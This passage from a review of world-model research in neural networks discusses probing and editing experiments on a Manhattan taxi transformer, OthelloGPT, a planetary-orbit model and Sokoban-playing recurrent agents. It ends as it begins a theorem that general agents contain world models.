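Manhattan's regular layout may have helped the probes. If the model's internal directions for intersections are arranged like the city, a probe could learn a general shift of one block north even if the model hasn't stored each street. The steering test is better evidence on this point because the model itself has to produce the next intersection. Together, the two results make it likely that the model has a largely correct street map, but not that the map is complete.

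### The teleportation edit

To find out whether the model uses its record of the taxi's position, Beckmann's team edited it. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, just south of its destination, and another intersection, T, is just west of the destination. The model would normally go north. At layer 11, the researchers changed its activity *h* to

*h* + 1.5*u*(T) − 1.5*u*(X)

where *u*(T) and *u*(X) are the directions for the two intersections. If the model chooses turns by this record, it should now go east, as if the taxi were at T.

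In 200 such cases, the model chose the turn that was right for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead. They then repeated the test in 24,877 cases covering 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of the intersections, the edit succeeded more than half the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses its record of position, at least for the last turn of a ride.

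### Tracking the taxi and heading for the goal

The model appears to work out each position from earlier ones instead of starting again from the full list of turns. In rides 27 to 34 turns long, removing position information from all earlier steps cut the accuracy of decoding the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping that information for just the last six steps restored accuracy to 91.7%. Removing the record of which turns the taxi had taken left accuracy at 99.0%.

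The taxi's position determines which turns are legal, but not which of them leads towards the destination. To choose between them, the model uses what Beckmann's team call a goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination, and used the model's average activity in each group to define a plane in which the angle represents that bearing. On new rides, the angle gave the bearing with a median error of 18°. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction for the next 12 turns, also with a median error of 18°.

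Removing the compass left more than 99% of turns legal, but the taxi often failed to arrive. For destinations 18 to 32 turns away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%. For those three to six turns away, it fell from 100% to 68%. Removing a random plane instead made almost no difference.

Like the goal vector in Banino's agent, the compass gives the direction of the goal but not the streets that lead there. A model could combine the compass with the map by taking a legal turn that points roughly towards the goal. Beckmann's team don't report whether the model also searches its map for a route, so their evidence supports a map of available turns and where they lead, but not planning.

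The model's wandering is weak evidence that it can't take direct routes. On one set of trips, its successful rides averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length, as might be expected after training on random walks. Editing its internal activity along a single direction reduced this to 1.3 times, while the share of rides that ended at the goal fell only from 95% to 89%.

### Many intersections in few dimensions

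If the model's map is this good, its illegal turns need another explanation, and Beckmann's team attribute most of them to superposition. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with the hypothesis that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving those features overlapping directions. The taxi model has 4,516 directions for intersections but only 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of those dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the directions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so a signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

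A simplified example with three intersections and two dimensions shows how this can cause errors. P's direction is (1, 0), Q's is (0.67, 0.74), 48° from P's, and R's is (0, 1), at right angles to P's. The taxi is at P, so the model produces a signal of strength *s* in P's direction. Other activity adds noise of (0, 3), for a total of (*s*, 3). Each intersection's score is the component of this total along that intersection's direction: *s* for P, about 0.67*s* + 2.2 for Q, and 3 for R.

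| Strength of the signal for P | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | P |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | Q |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | R |

The noise is the same in every row. When the signal weakens to 5, the model's activity points most strongly to Q, whose direction overlaps with P's. When it weakens to 1, even the unrelated R scores higher than P. Beckmann's team produced the same kind of error in the real model. At moments when the model had the taxi's position right, they weakened the position signal and added noise, and the model began to choose illegal turns.

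### Why grouping intersections hides many errors

The model represents intersections that offer the same legal turns by similar directions, an arrangement Beckmann's team call "affordance packing". Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for the intersection's own set than to the average for any other set. So if the model treats a taxi at P as though it were at Q, its next turn will often still be legal.

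If the next turn is legal, the model may correct itself using the positions it has stored for earlier steps. When it recovered from an error, the wrong intersection typically had exactly the same legal turns as the right one. When it made an illegal turn because it had confused two overlapping intersections, the two typically shared only a third of their legal turns. When the signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection scored highest, that intersection typically shared no legal turns with the right one.

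The grouping may begin as a heuristic from which the map develops. Beckmann's team trained a smaller model on random walks and examined it at 12 points during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 updates, its directions already gave the exact set of legal turns for 87% of intersections, but the researchers could decode only 9% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. By the end, they could decode 99.6%. Vafa and others, using an inductive bias probe, have criticised this kind of grouping, but in the taxi model it coexists with a detailed map.

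### From a detour to an illegal turn

The hardest version of the detour test replaces 75% of turns with adversarial ones, which nearly always lead away from the destination. A single forced turn does little harm, because the position signal changes about as much after a forced turn as after one the model chose.

But the forced turns accumulate, so by the 60th turn a typical taxi is still about 30 turns from its destination. The model rarely encountered this in training, where a typical ride starts only nine turns from its destination. Moments when a taxi has taken at least 40 turns and has at least 20 left make up 32% of the detour test but only 0.4% of ordinary rides.

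The position signal is weaker in this unfamiliar situation, and noise increases as a ride gets longer. Eventually another intersection scores higher than the taxi's real one, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. In 82% of the illegal turns in the detour test, a wrong intersection had the highest score. In most of the rest, the right intersection still scored highest, but other intersections influenced the choice or the model had also begun to favour ending the ride.

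To test the effect of distance, Beckmann's team took 800 unfinished rides and changed only the name of the destination, from a nearby corner to a distant one. The position signal became weaker in 87% of them. The team doesn't know why the model learned to do this. Changing the destination also makes the earlier turns less typical of a ride to that place, so distance may not be the only cause.

The same problem affects Vafa and colleagues' compression score. Beckmann's team examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the model represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, so the failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most four turns away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore depends heavily on how difficult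 the rest of the ride is, and a low score doesn't show that the model failed to represent the shared intersection.

### Was it a false failure?

If the model fails detours only because it loses track of the taxi, restoring the correct position should make it succeed. After every turn, Beckmann's team added the correct intersection's direction to the model's activations at layer 11. In the test Vafa's team used for their reconstructed map, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the detour test, the success rate rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

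The repair improves the success rate, but more than a quarter of detour rides still fail. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with illegal turns. In a larger run without the repair, the taxi stopped at the goal in 63.6% of 10,000 rides, made an illegal turn in 25.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%. Turning every ride with an illegal turn into a success would have raised the success rate by about 26 points, but the repair raised it by only about nine.

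The repair may have been incomplete, because it strengthened the correct signal but left the noise. For some kinds of error in the map-reconstruction test, clearing the noise just before an illegal turn worked better. For example, when the model had confused two overlapping intersections, clearing the noise removed 80% of the probability the model gave to illegal turns, while strengthening the signal removed 56%. Beckmann's team don't report how many detours the model completes with the noise cleared throughout the ride. Poor tracking could explain most of the remaining failures, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

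These success rates aren't directly comparable with the original results either. Beckmann's team count a detour as successful only if the model produces the end marker at the destination, while Vafa's team reported the share of valid rides, which was 51% in the same version of the test. The repair therefore raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%, not from 51%.

If the detour test is meant to detect a map of the streets, it wrongly failed the random-walk model. The teleportation and steering results are hard to explain if the model's map is as incoherent as the one Vafa's team drew. Beckmann's team also found a kind of mistake that Vafa's control for transcription errors had missed. But the test did detect a real weakness, because an agent needs to keep track of its position to get round a detour. Beckmann's team make a similar distinction when they argue that researchers should study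 "world modeling", meaning the several abilities involved, instead of asking only whether a model has a world model.

No independent group appears to have replicated the analysis yet, though the code is public. Replication would be especially useful for the classification of errors, which depends on thresholds the researchers chose.

### The models trained on efficient routes

Beckmann's team applied the same measurements to Vafa's other two models. In this table, "teleportation" is the share of intersections where the edit worked more than half the time, and "streets" is the accuracy of the probing test.

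| Training set | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Teleportation | Streets | Error in steering by the compass | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° | 63.1% |

The two models trained on efficient routes had no reliable general map of the intersections, as their failures on the detour test had suggested. Those failures might have reflected only the unfamiliarity of detours, but Beckmann's team decoded positions during rides like those each model had trained on, and the map was still hard to find. Both models did have a working compass, so they had learned to head towards a goal without such a map.

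Despite the low decoding figures, the models usually had information about the taxi's position. Vafa's location probe was right more than 90% of the time on both models. On the shortest-path model, Beckmann's team found that a linear probe was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for their own method of averages. But the teleportation edit succeeded in only 20.5% of cases when they used the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% when they used the averages. As with the probes for people's birth years, the directions that were best for decoding were not the best for changing the model's output.

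The shortest-path model therefore encodes the position, but there is much less evidence that it uses it as a map. It can find the shortest route on familiar kinds of trip, which suggests that it has learned more than a sense of direction. It may store streets differently depending on the route, a pattern that averaging over many rides would blur. Storing streets this way would help on the trips it was trained on, but could leave it without a usable route after a forced turn.

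Model size doesn't explain the gap between models trained on different datasets. The noisy-path model is as large as the random-walk model, but its map is no easier to find than the shortest-path model's.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

Another way to encourage the model to form a map is to change what it has to predict. An ordinary transformer learns to predict the next turn and can look back at the whole ride so far at every step, so it has no direct incentive to store the taxi's current position in one place. Teoh and colleagues add that incentive with a method called next-latent prediction, or NextLat.

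During training, a small second network has to predict the transformer's final-layer activity after each turn, *h*(*t* + 1), from the activity before it, *h*(*t*), and the turn itself. Suppose the final layer represents the taxi's position, the taxi is at P, and the next turn is east. The second network can then predict *h*(*t* + 1) only by learning where going east from P leads. The system therefore has to learn how actions change the state it represents, which is close to the definition of a world model.

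Training adjusts both networks to reduce three errors:

- the transformer's error in predicting the next turn
- the distance between the predicted activity and the real *h*(*t* + 1)
- the difference between the turn probabilities that the predicted and real activity would produce

In the taxi experiments, the second network also predicted activity eight steps ahead by repeatedly using its own predictions as input. The training procedure treats the real future activity as a fixed target. This helps prevent the transformer from giving every position the same activity, which would make prediction easy. After training, the transformer runs without the second network.

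Teoh and colleagues prove that if the transformer predicts the next turn perfectly and the second network predicts the next activity perfectly, then *h*(*t*) must contain everything from the ride so far that helps predict its future. They call such a summary a belief state. The proof works because *h*(*t*) gives the probabilities of the next turn, *h*(*t*) and that turn give *h*(*t* + 1), and these two steps can be repeated to the end of the ride.

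The theorem allows two routes to P to produce different activity, because a belief state must contain all the useful information but may also contain irrelevant details, such as which route the taxi took. In practice, training did make the final layer more compact. By one measure, its activity used the equivalent of 53 dimensions, compared with 160 for a model trained only to predict the next turn.

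Teoh's team also reported better map and detour scores. Beckmann's team later tested the same two models on a harder set of detours. The two models had the same number of layers, and both were trained on random walks.

| Measurement | Tested by | Next-turn prediction only | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Teoh and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Valid rides, 75% random detours | Teoh and colleagues | 85% | 95% |
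| Compression | Beckmann and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Successful rides, 75% adversarial detours | Beckmann and colleagues | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Streets, by the probing test | Beckmann and colleagues | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps at which a wrong intersection scored highest | Beckmann and colleagues | 0.56% | 0.24% |

The maps reconstructed from the models' routes improved too. Teoh's team found that the false streets in the NextLat model's map were sparse and mostly short-range. But they tested only pairs of corners up to 50 turns apart, whereas Vafa's team had allowed up to 100. Teoh's team chose the lower limit so that failures would reflect the models' maps and not their difficulty in planning long trips. The limit probably also removed many of the moments, late in a ride and far from the goal, when the random-walk model loses track of its position.

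Next-latent prediction clearly made the streets easier to decode and position errors rarer. But the better internal map barely helped on adversarial detours, the hardest test, where the gain was only one percentage point. Teoh's team matched its result on random detours by training a model to predict several future turns directly.

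## An Othello transformer and the local rules behind its board state

In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares all over the board, whereas a turn in Manhattan changes only the taxi's location.

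In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only to predict the next move in Othello games, using only lists of moves. The model received each square's name as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no information that C4 is directly below B4, or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

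In games it hadn't seen, the synthetic model's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained model. To check that the synthetic model hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

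Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the synthetic model's activity. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than probes on an untrained model. A small non-linear network cut the error to 1.7%, so the researchers concluded that the model stored the board in a non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board in the same model. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the probes were up to 99.6% accurate.

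A simplified example shows why the choice of labels matters. Suppose one number in the model's activity is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and another is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these two numbers separates same-sign pairs from opposite-sign pairs. The first probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the model represents them as the current player's or the opponent's.

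Both teams also edited the model's internal board state. Li and colleagues changed the model's activity until their probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity.

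This is very good evidence that the model uses its record of the board. The record also comes close to meeting all the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed for a world model, since a linear function can compute the board from the model's activity but not from the list of moves, and the model's output depends on the record.

However, the model may not always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where the full board state first appeared. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the board state still changed the model's moves in late positions, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model uses several methods at once.

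### Detours in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of detour test on both of Li's models as on the taxi models, replacing some of each model's chosen moves with other legal ones. The table shows the share of games in which every move was legal.

| Model and detours | None | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
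| Championship, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Championship, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 1% detours, about 55% of 60-move games would have no replacements, and the championship model completed only slightly more than that. As with the shortest-path taxi model, a single forced move usually made it fail. It also scored 0.00 on compression, compared with 0.98 for the synthetic model.

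The championship model's board was also harder to read. Even the best non-linear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares, so the failures probably reflect a worse record of the board and not just unfamiliar moves. It is less clear why the record was worse. One possible reason is that expert games contain few odd moves, but another is that the synthetic model trained on nearly 180 times as many games. The synthetic model's random training games, like the random taxi rides, also already resembled games with detours.

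### One rule on a real position

The edits show how the model uses the board state but not how it computes that state. A 2024 analysis concluded that it uses a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules that each deal with a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one rule from that analysis, which a single neuron in an early layer implements. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs.

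The position below comes from the game F4, D3, C4, B3, B4, B5. Letters mark rows and numbers mark columns, and black (●) is about to play at A4, marked ×.

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | × | | |
| **B** | ○ | ○ | ○ | |
| **C** | | ○ | | |
| **D** | ○ | ● | ○ | |
| **E** | | ● | ● | |
| **F** | | ● | | |

Black's move traps the white discs at B4 and C4 against the black disc at D4. All three squares are now black, as the rule predicts. The rule doesn't need a condition that D4 is occupied, because the four centre squares are never empty.

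If black plays C6 first and white replies at G4, white traps the black discs at D4, E4 and F4, so the column is white from B4 to G4. Black can still play A4, because that move traps the white disc at B5 against the new disc at C6. But it flips nothing in the column, because there is no black disc at the other end. The rule still applies, and it is wrong about all three squares.

The model can still get the board right if other rules outweigh this one. Suppose this neuron adds 2 points to "black" for C4, and two other neurons that respond to white's move at G4 add 1.5 points each to "white". White's total is then 3 and black's is 2, so the model correctly represents C4 as white. On the bag-of-heuristics account, the model computes the whole board by adding up contributions like these.

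Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron's activity. In one late layer, the answers explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that responded when a particular line of discs made a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different line made the move legal. The neurons therefore affect the moves their rules describe. But in most cases the probability did not fall that far, and the researchers acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms.

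The rules they found are also concentrated in the layers that turn the board into legal moves. Such rules are not necessarily heuristics. For example, a move to the corner A1 is legal if a line of one to six opposing discs runs from it to one of the player's own discs in any of three directions. There are 18 such patterns, and neurons that together detected all 18 would apply the rule of the game exactly. The rule about A4, however, can give the wrong answer.

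There is less evidence that the model builds the board itself out of local rules. Singh and colleagues found that the earlier layers, which build the board, seem to represent it across many neurons. They also cite later research that found circuits for carrying colour changes from one move to the next, and these circuits don't fit the rule-based account.

### Does a board computed piecemeal count?

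One view is that a board state computed by many local rules still counts as a world model, as long as the transformer has a single record of the board and uses it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes a world model to be a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly treats the Othello transformer as having a hidden model of the board and rules.

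The design of a transformer also makes a neat procedure difficult. The obvious way to track a game is to update the board after each move, starting from the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and the model has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, and even an exact method split up this way might look like many small checks.

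The opposite answer is that a world model should also capture how actions change the world, which a collection of local rules doesn't do in general. The rule about A4 applies only to A4, whereas a person who understands trapping can apply the idea to any square, or to a larger board, without learning it again. Rules that are only usually right are also likely to fail in rare positions, however well they work in ordinary games.

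The first answer seems right about the board state. The model has a single record of the board, and editing that record changes the model's moves in the right way, even when the edited board is impossible. But the edits put a board directly into the model's activity, so they don't test how the model works out the board from moves. Detours don't test this well either, because the synthetic model was trained on random moves.

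A better test would be to search for legal games in which the common rules give wrong answers, as in the second version of the game above. If the model still got the board right, its rules would together be a good model of how moves change the board. If it often failed, it would have a world model of the current state but only heuristics for updating that state.

### Teaching the model something new

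In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for a world model by examining a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way instead of another. A model that understands Othello in terms of the board should also use the board when it learns a new task.

Unlike a linear probe, their inductive bias probe tests behaviour. The researchers randomly label each board 0 or 1 and briefly train the model to predict the labels from 100 examples. They do this 100 times with different labels, then look at the model's answers for other games. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should always get the same answer, and two that lead to different boards should get unrelated answers. The model gets a score for each of these criteria, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

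| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello didn't improve the first score and lowered the second, even though 99.9% of the trained model's preferred moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model groups boards by their legal next moves. Pairs of different boards got 0.458 on the second score when they had the same legal moves and 0.625 when their legal moves differed. When they trained a model to reconstruct the full board, it often produced a wrong board that had the right legal moves.

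The model may still have a record of the board. The taxi model grouped intersections by their legal turns but also had a detailed map. The Othello result may also have a simpler explanation. Random labels don't depend on how similar two boards are, so boards that differ by one disc are as likely to get different labels as the same one. A model that stores the board square by square will tend to give similar boards similar answers, which will lower its score.

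This problem could be serious because all the test boards came from playing the same ten opening moves in different orders, so many of them must have been similar. Boards with the same legal moves also tend to have similar discs, and the comparison doesn't separate these two kinds of similarity.

Training on Othello helped a lot on tasks that depend more naturally on the board. Accuracy at judging which colour had more discs was 95.6% for the trained transformer and 75.4% for the untrained one. For judging whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. One would expect this if the trained model had useful information about the board.

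Vafa and colleagues argue that models that do better on the inductive bias probe also do better on these tasks. They combine the two probe scores into one and report its correlations with accuracy on three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten models, trained and untrained, gives almost the same figures, but all negative, so models with higher combined scores tended to do worse. The untrained recurrent network has an extreme score that accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations stay negative without it. These results therefore don't support using the probe to predict how well a model will adapt.

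### Planets and the law of gravity

In their other main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planet positions, each from a different simulated solar system, to predict where the planets would go next. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets didn't move.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model had also learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

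F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

The researchers trained the model further to predict the force and then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

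Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model has "piecemeal heuristics" and behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The second claim is too strong, because the same trained network made all the predictions, and the five formulas may just be five poor fits to one complicated set of errors. The control shows that the search works when the predictions follow a simple law, so the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law.

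Another objection is that a model can predict orbits without representing force. Kepler described planets as moving in ellipses decades before Newton explained why. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could hardly have learned that mass from the positions.

The researchers partly dealt with this problem by giving the model two true force values from each test orbit, which would have let it infer the effect of the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still didn't recover the law. They then had the original model learn simple weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and velocities from 100 examples, and it generalised poorly too.

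These results are good evidence that the model doesn't organise new learning around Newton's variables. But it could still have a world model in other terms, such as the shape of each orbit and the planet's place on it, just as the Othello model represents "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Vafa and colleagues don't report looking for such a representation inside the orbit model. Researchers could train linear probes to read the orbit's shape from the model's activations, then edit the activations to encode a different shape and see whether the predicted path changes to match.

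## A Sokoban agent that plans, and a theorem about agents with many goals

The Othello edits showed that a transformer uses its record of the current board. They couldn't show whether it works out where a series of moves will lead, because its task was only to name a legal next move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player who doesn't look ahead soon gets stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent that plays Sokoban well makes plans.

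The player walks around an 8 × 8 grid, in which some squares are walls, and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box in a doorway can cut off everything behind it.

The agent is a recurrent network of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It had no built-in model of the game and learned only from rewards, mainly 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. After 250 million moves of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. Its memory has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

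Sokoban tests whether an agent can work out the effects of its actions. Unlike the mazes, it doesn't test memory for a layout, because the agent sees the whole board at every move.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

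These probes did far better than probes that received the contents of the square itself. That baseline is easy to beat, since one square reveals little about the walls around it. But the directions decoded for all 64 squares also mostly formed paths that took boxes to targets.

The researchers also tried to decode the agent's move at each of the next ten turns. These probes had 64 times as many weights and took a whole layer as input, but they did only slightly better than probes that received the raw board. The agent apparently stores its plan as a direction for each square on the route, rather than as a list of moves.

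### How the plan grows

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after every internal step to watch it form. It grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once, until the pieces met. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few internal steps, it switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

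These examples come from levels the researchers designed, and they don't show how often the agent corrects itself. Making the agent wait before its first move gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor. A second target sits in the corridor's entrance, with another box beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor permanently.

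The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. The agent solved at least half of the 2-square levels without waiting. To solve half of the levels at 6, 10 and 14 squares, it had to wait one, two and three moves. A heuristic such as "never push a box into a doorway" would work equally fast for any corridor length. The agent instead needed about one more move of waiting for every four extra squares, as expected if the plan spreads back from the far end at a steady speed.

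### Steering the agent onto the long route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows the decoded plan by editing that plan. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Both routes were open from the start, and without an edit the agent took the short one.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity at every square of the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along that route. The agent had to fill in the rest of the long route itself, and an edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

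| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can deter the agent from taking it. Their success varied widely between sets of random directions. The probe directions still worked much better, especially in the third layer.

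Editing the agent's memory could also replace giving it time to think. In another 200 levels with a corridor that the agent could block, it solved none without that time. When the researchers wrote part of the right plan into its memory, such as a step into the corridor, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

### The same kind of agent on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of this type and edited its plans on difficult levels from a standard collection. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

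On these levels, changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect only 49.3% of the time, and changing the agent's own direction did so 7.1% of the time. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. Some of the failures are signs of planning, since the agent tended to ignore edits that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

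They also found that the agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level, even though every move lowers its score by a fraction of a point. Its plan grows by about 2.0 squares per move while it circles, compared with 1.4 at similar moments when it doesn't. Making the agent wait six moves before it started eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

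A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains why the edits to the agent's own direction did so badly. According to the paper, that part of the plan matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush's levels, the agent was walking to the boxes along a clear path, so the edits had a much better chance of working.

The follow-up also found the plan without using probes. Of the 96 numbers that the three layers store for each square, 59 contain parts of the plan. A high value for one of them might mean that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 numbers had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The earlier probes had given weight to numbers that were only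 correlated with the plan, which made edits based on those probes less effective.

The network's weights extend the plan from square to square. A high value for "right" on one square raises the value for "right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend paths backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. The weights therefore contain part of a model of how actions change the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main features in four other networks they had trained separately.

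Unlike the Othello neuron's rule about A4, this rule applies to every square. But the network's design made such a general rule easy to learn, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it applies the same weights everywhere. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

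It is also debatable whether the agent searches. Bush and colleagues think it does, working from both ends of a route at once. In 2024, Taufeeque's team tentatively disagreed, having found no sign that the agent assigns values to several plans and picks the best. The follow-up, however, found routes competing for the same box, with the stronger one suppressing the other. The shorter route tends to win because it connects box and target sooner, not because the network compares lengths. This still seems to be planning, since the network drops routes that its own predictions rule out, but it is a specialised and rather crude kind.

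### Changed walls and larger boards

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play, which turns Sokoban into a detour or shortcut test. In all five examples they show of a new wall blocking the planned route, the agent planned another route. They show five more in which a wall disappears and opens a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three and kept its old plan in two, much as Shamash's mice kept running to the edge of a wall that was no longer there. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent treats some plans as complete and stops looking for better ones.

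Ten examples can't establish a success rate. The agent could also see each change immediately, while a rat in a maze has to discover it.

Planning becomes less reliable on larger boards. The 2024 study replaced the agent's output stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, with one made from probes. On a varied set of levels, this version solved 45% of those that fitted the original board and 13% of those that were both taller and wider. Some of these failures may have other causes, because the new output stage didn't always choose the same move as the original and the larger levels may have been harder. But on plain zigzag corridors, the agent solved every board up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, no matter how long it waited.

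The follow-up got an agent to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The agent evidently had the right rule for extending a path, but its long plans had been fading, just as the taxi model's record of its position faded on long rides.

### From one agent to all capable agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

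The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, always observes its current state, and never chooses at random. A world model here means an estimate of the probabilities of moving between states under each action. This definition is stricter than one that requires only a record of the current state, like the Othello model's board.

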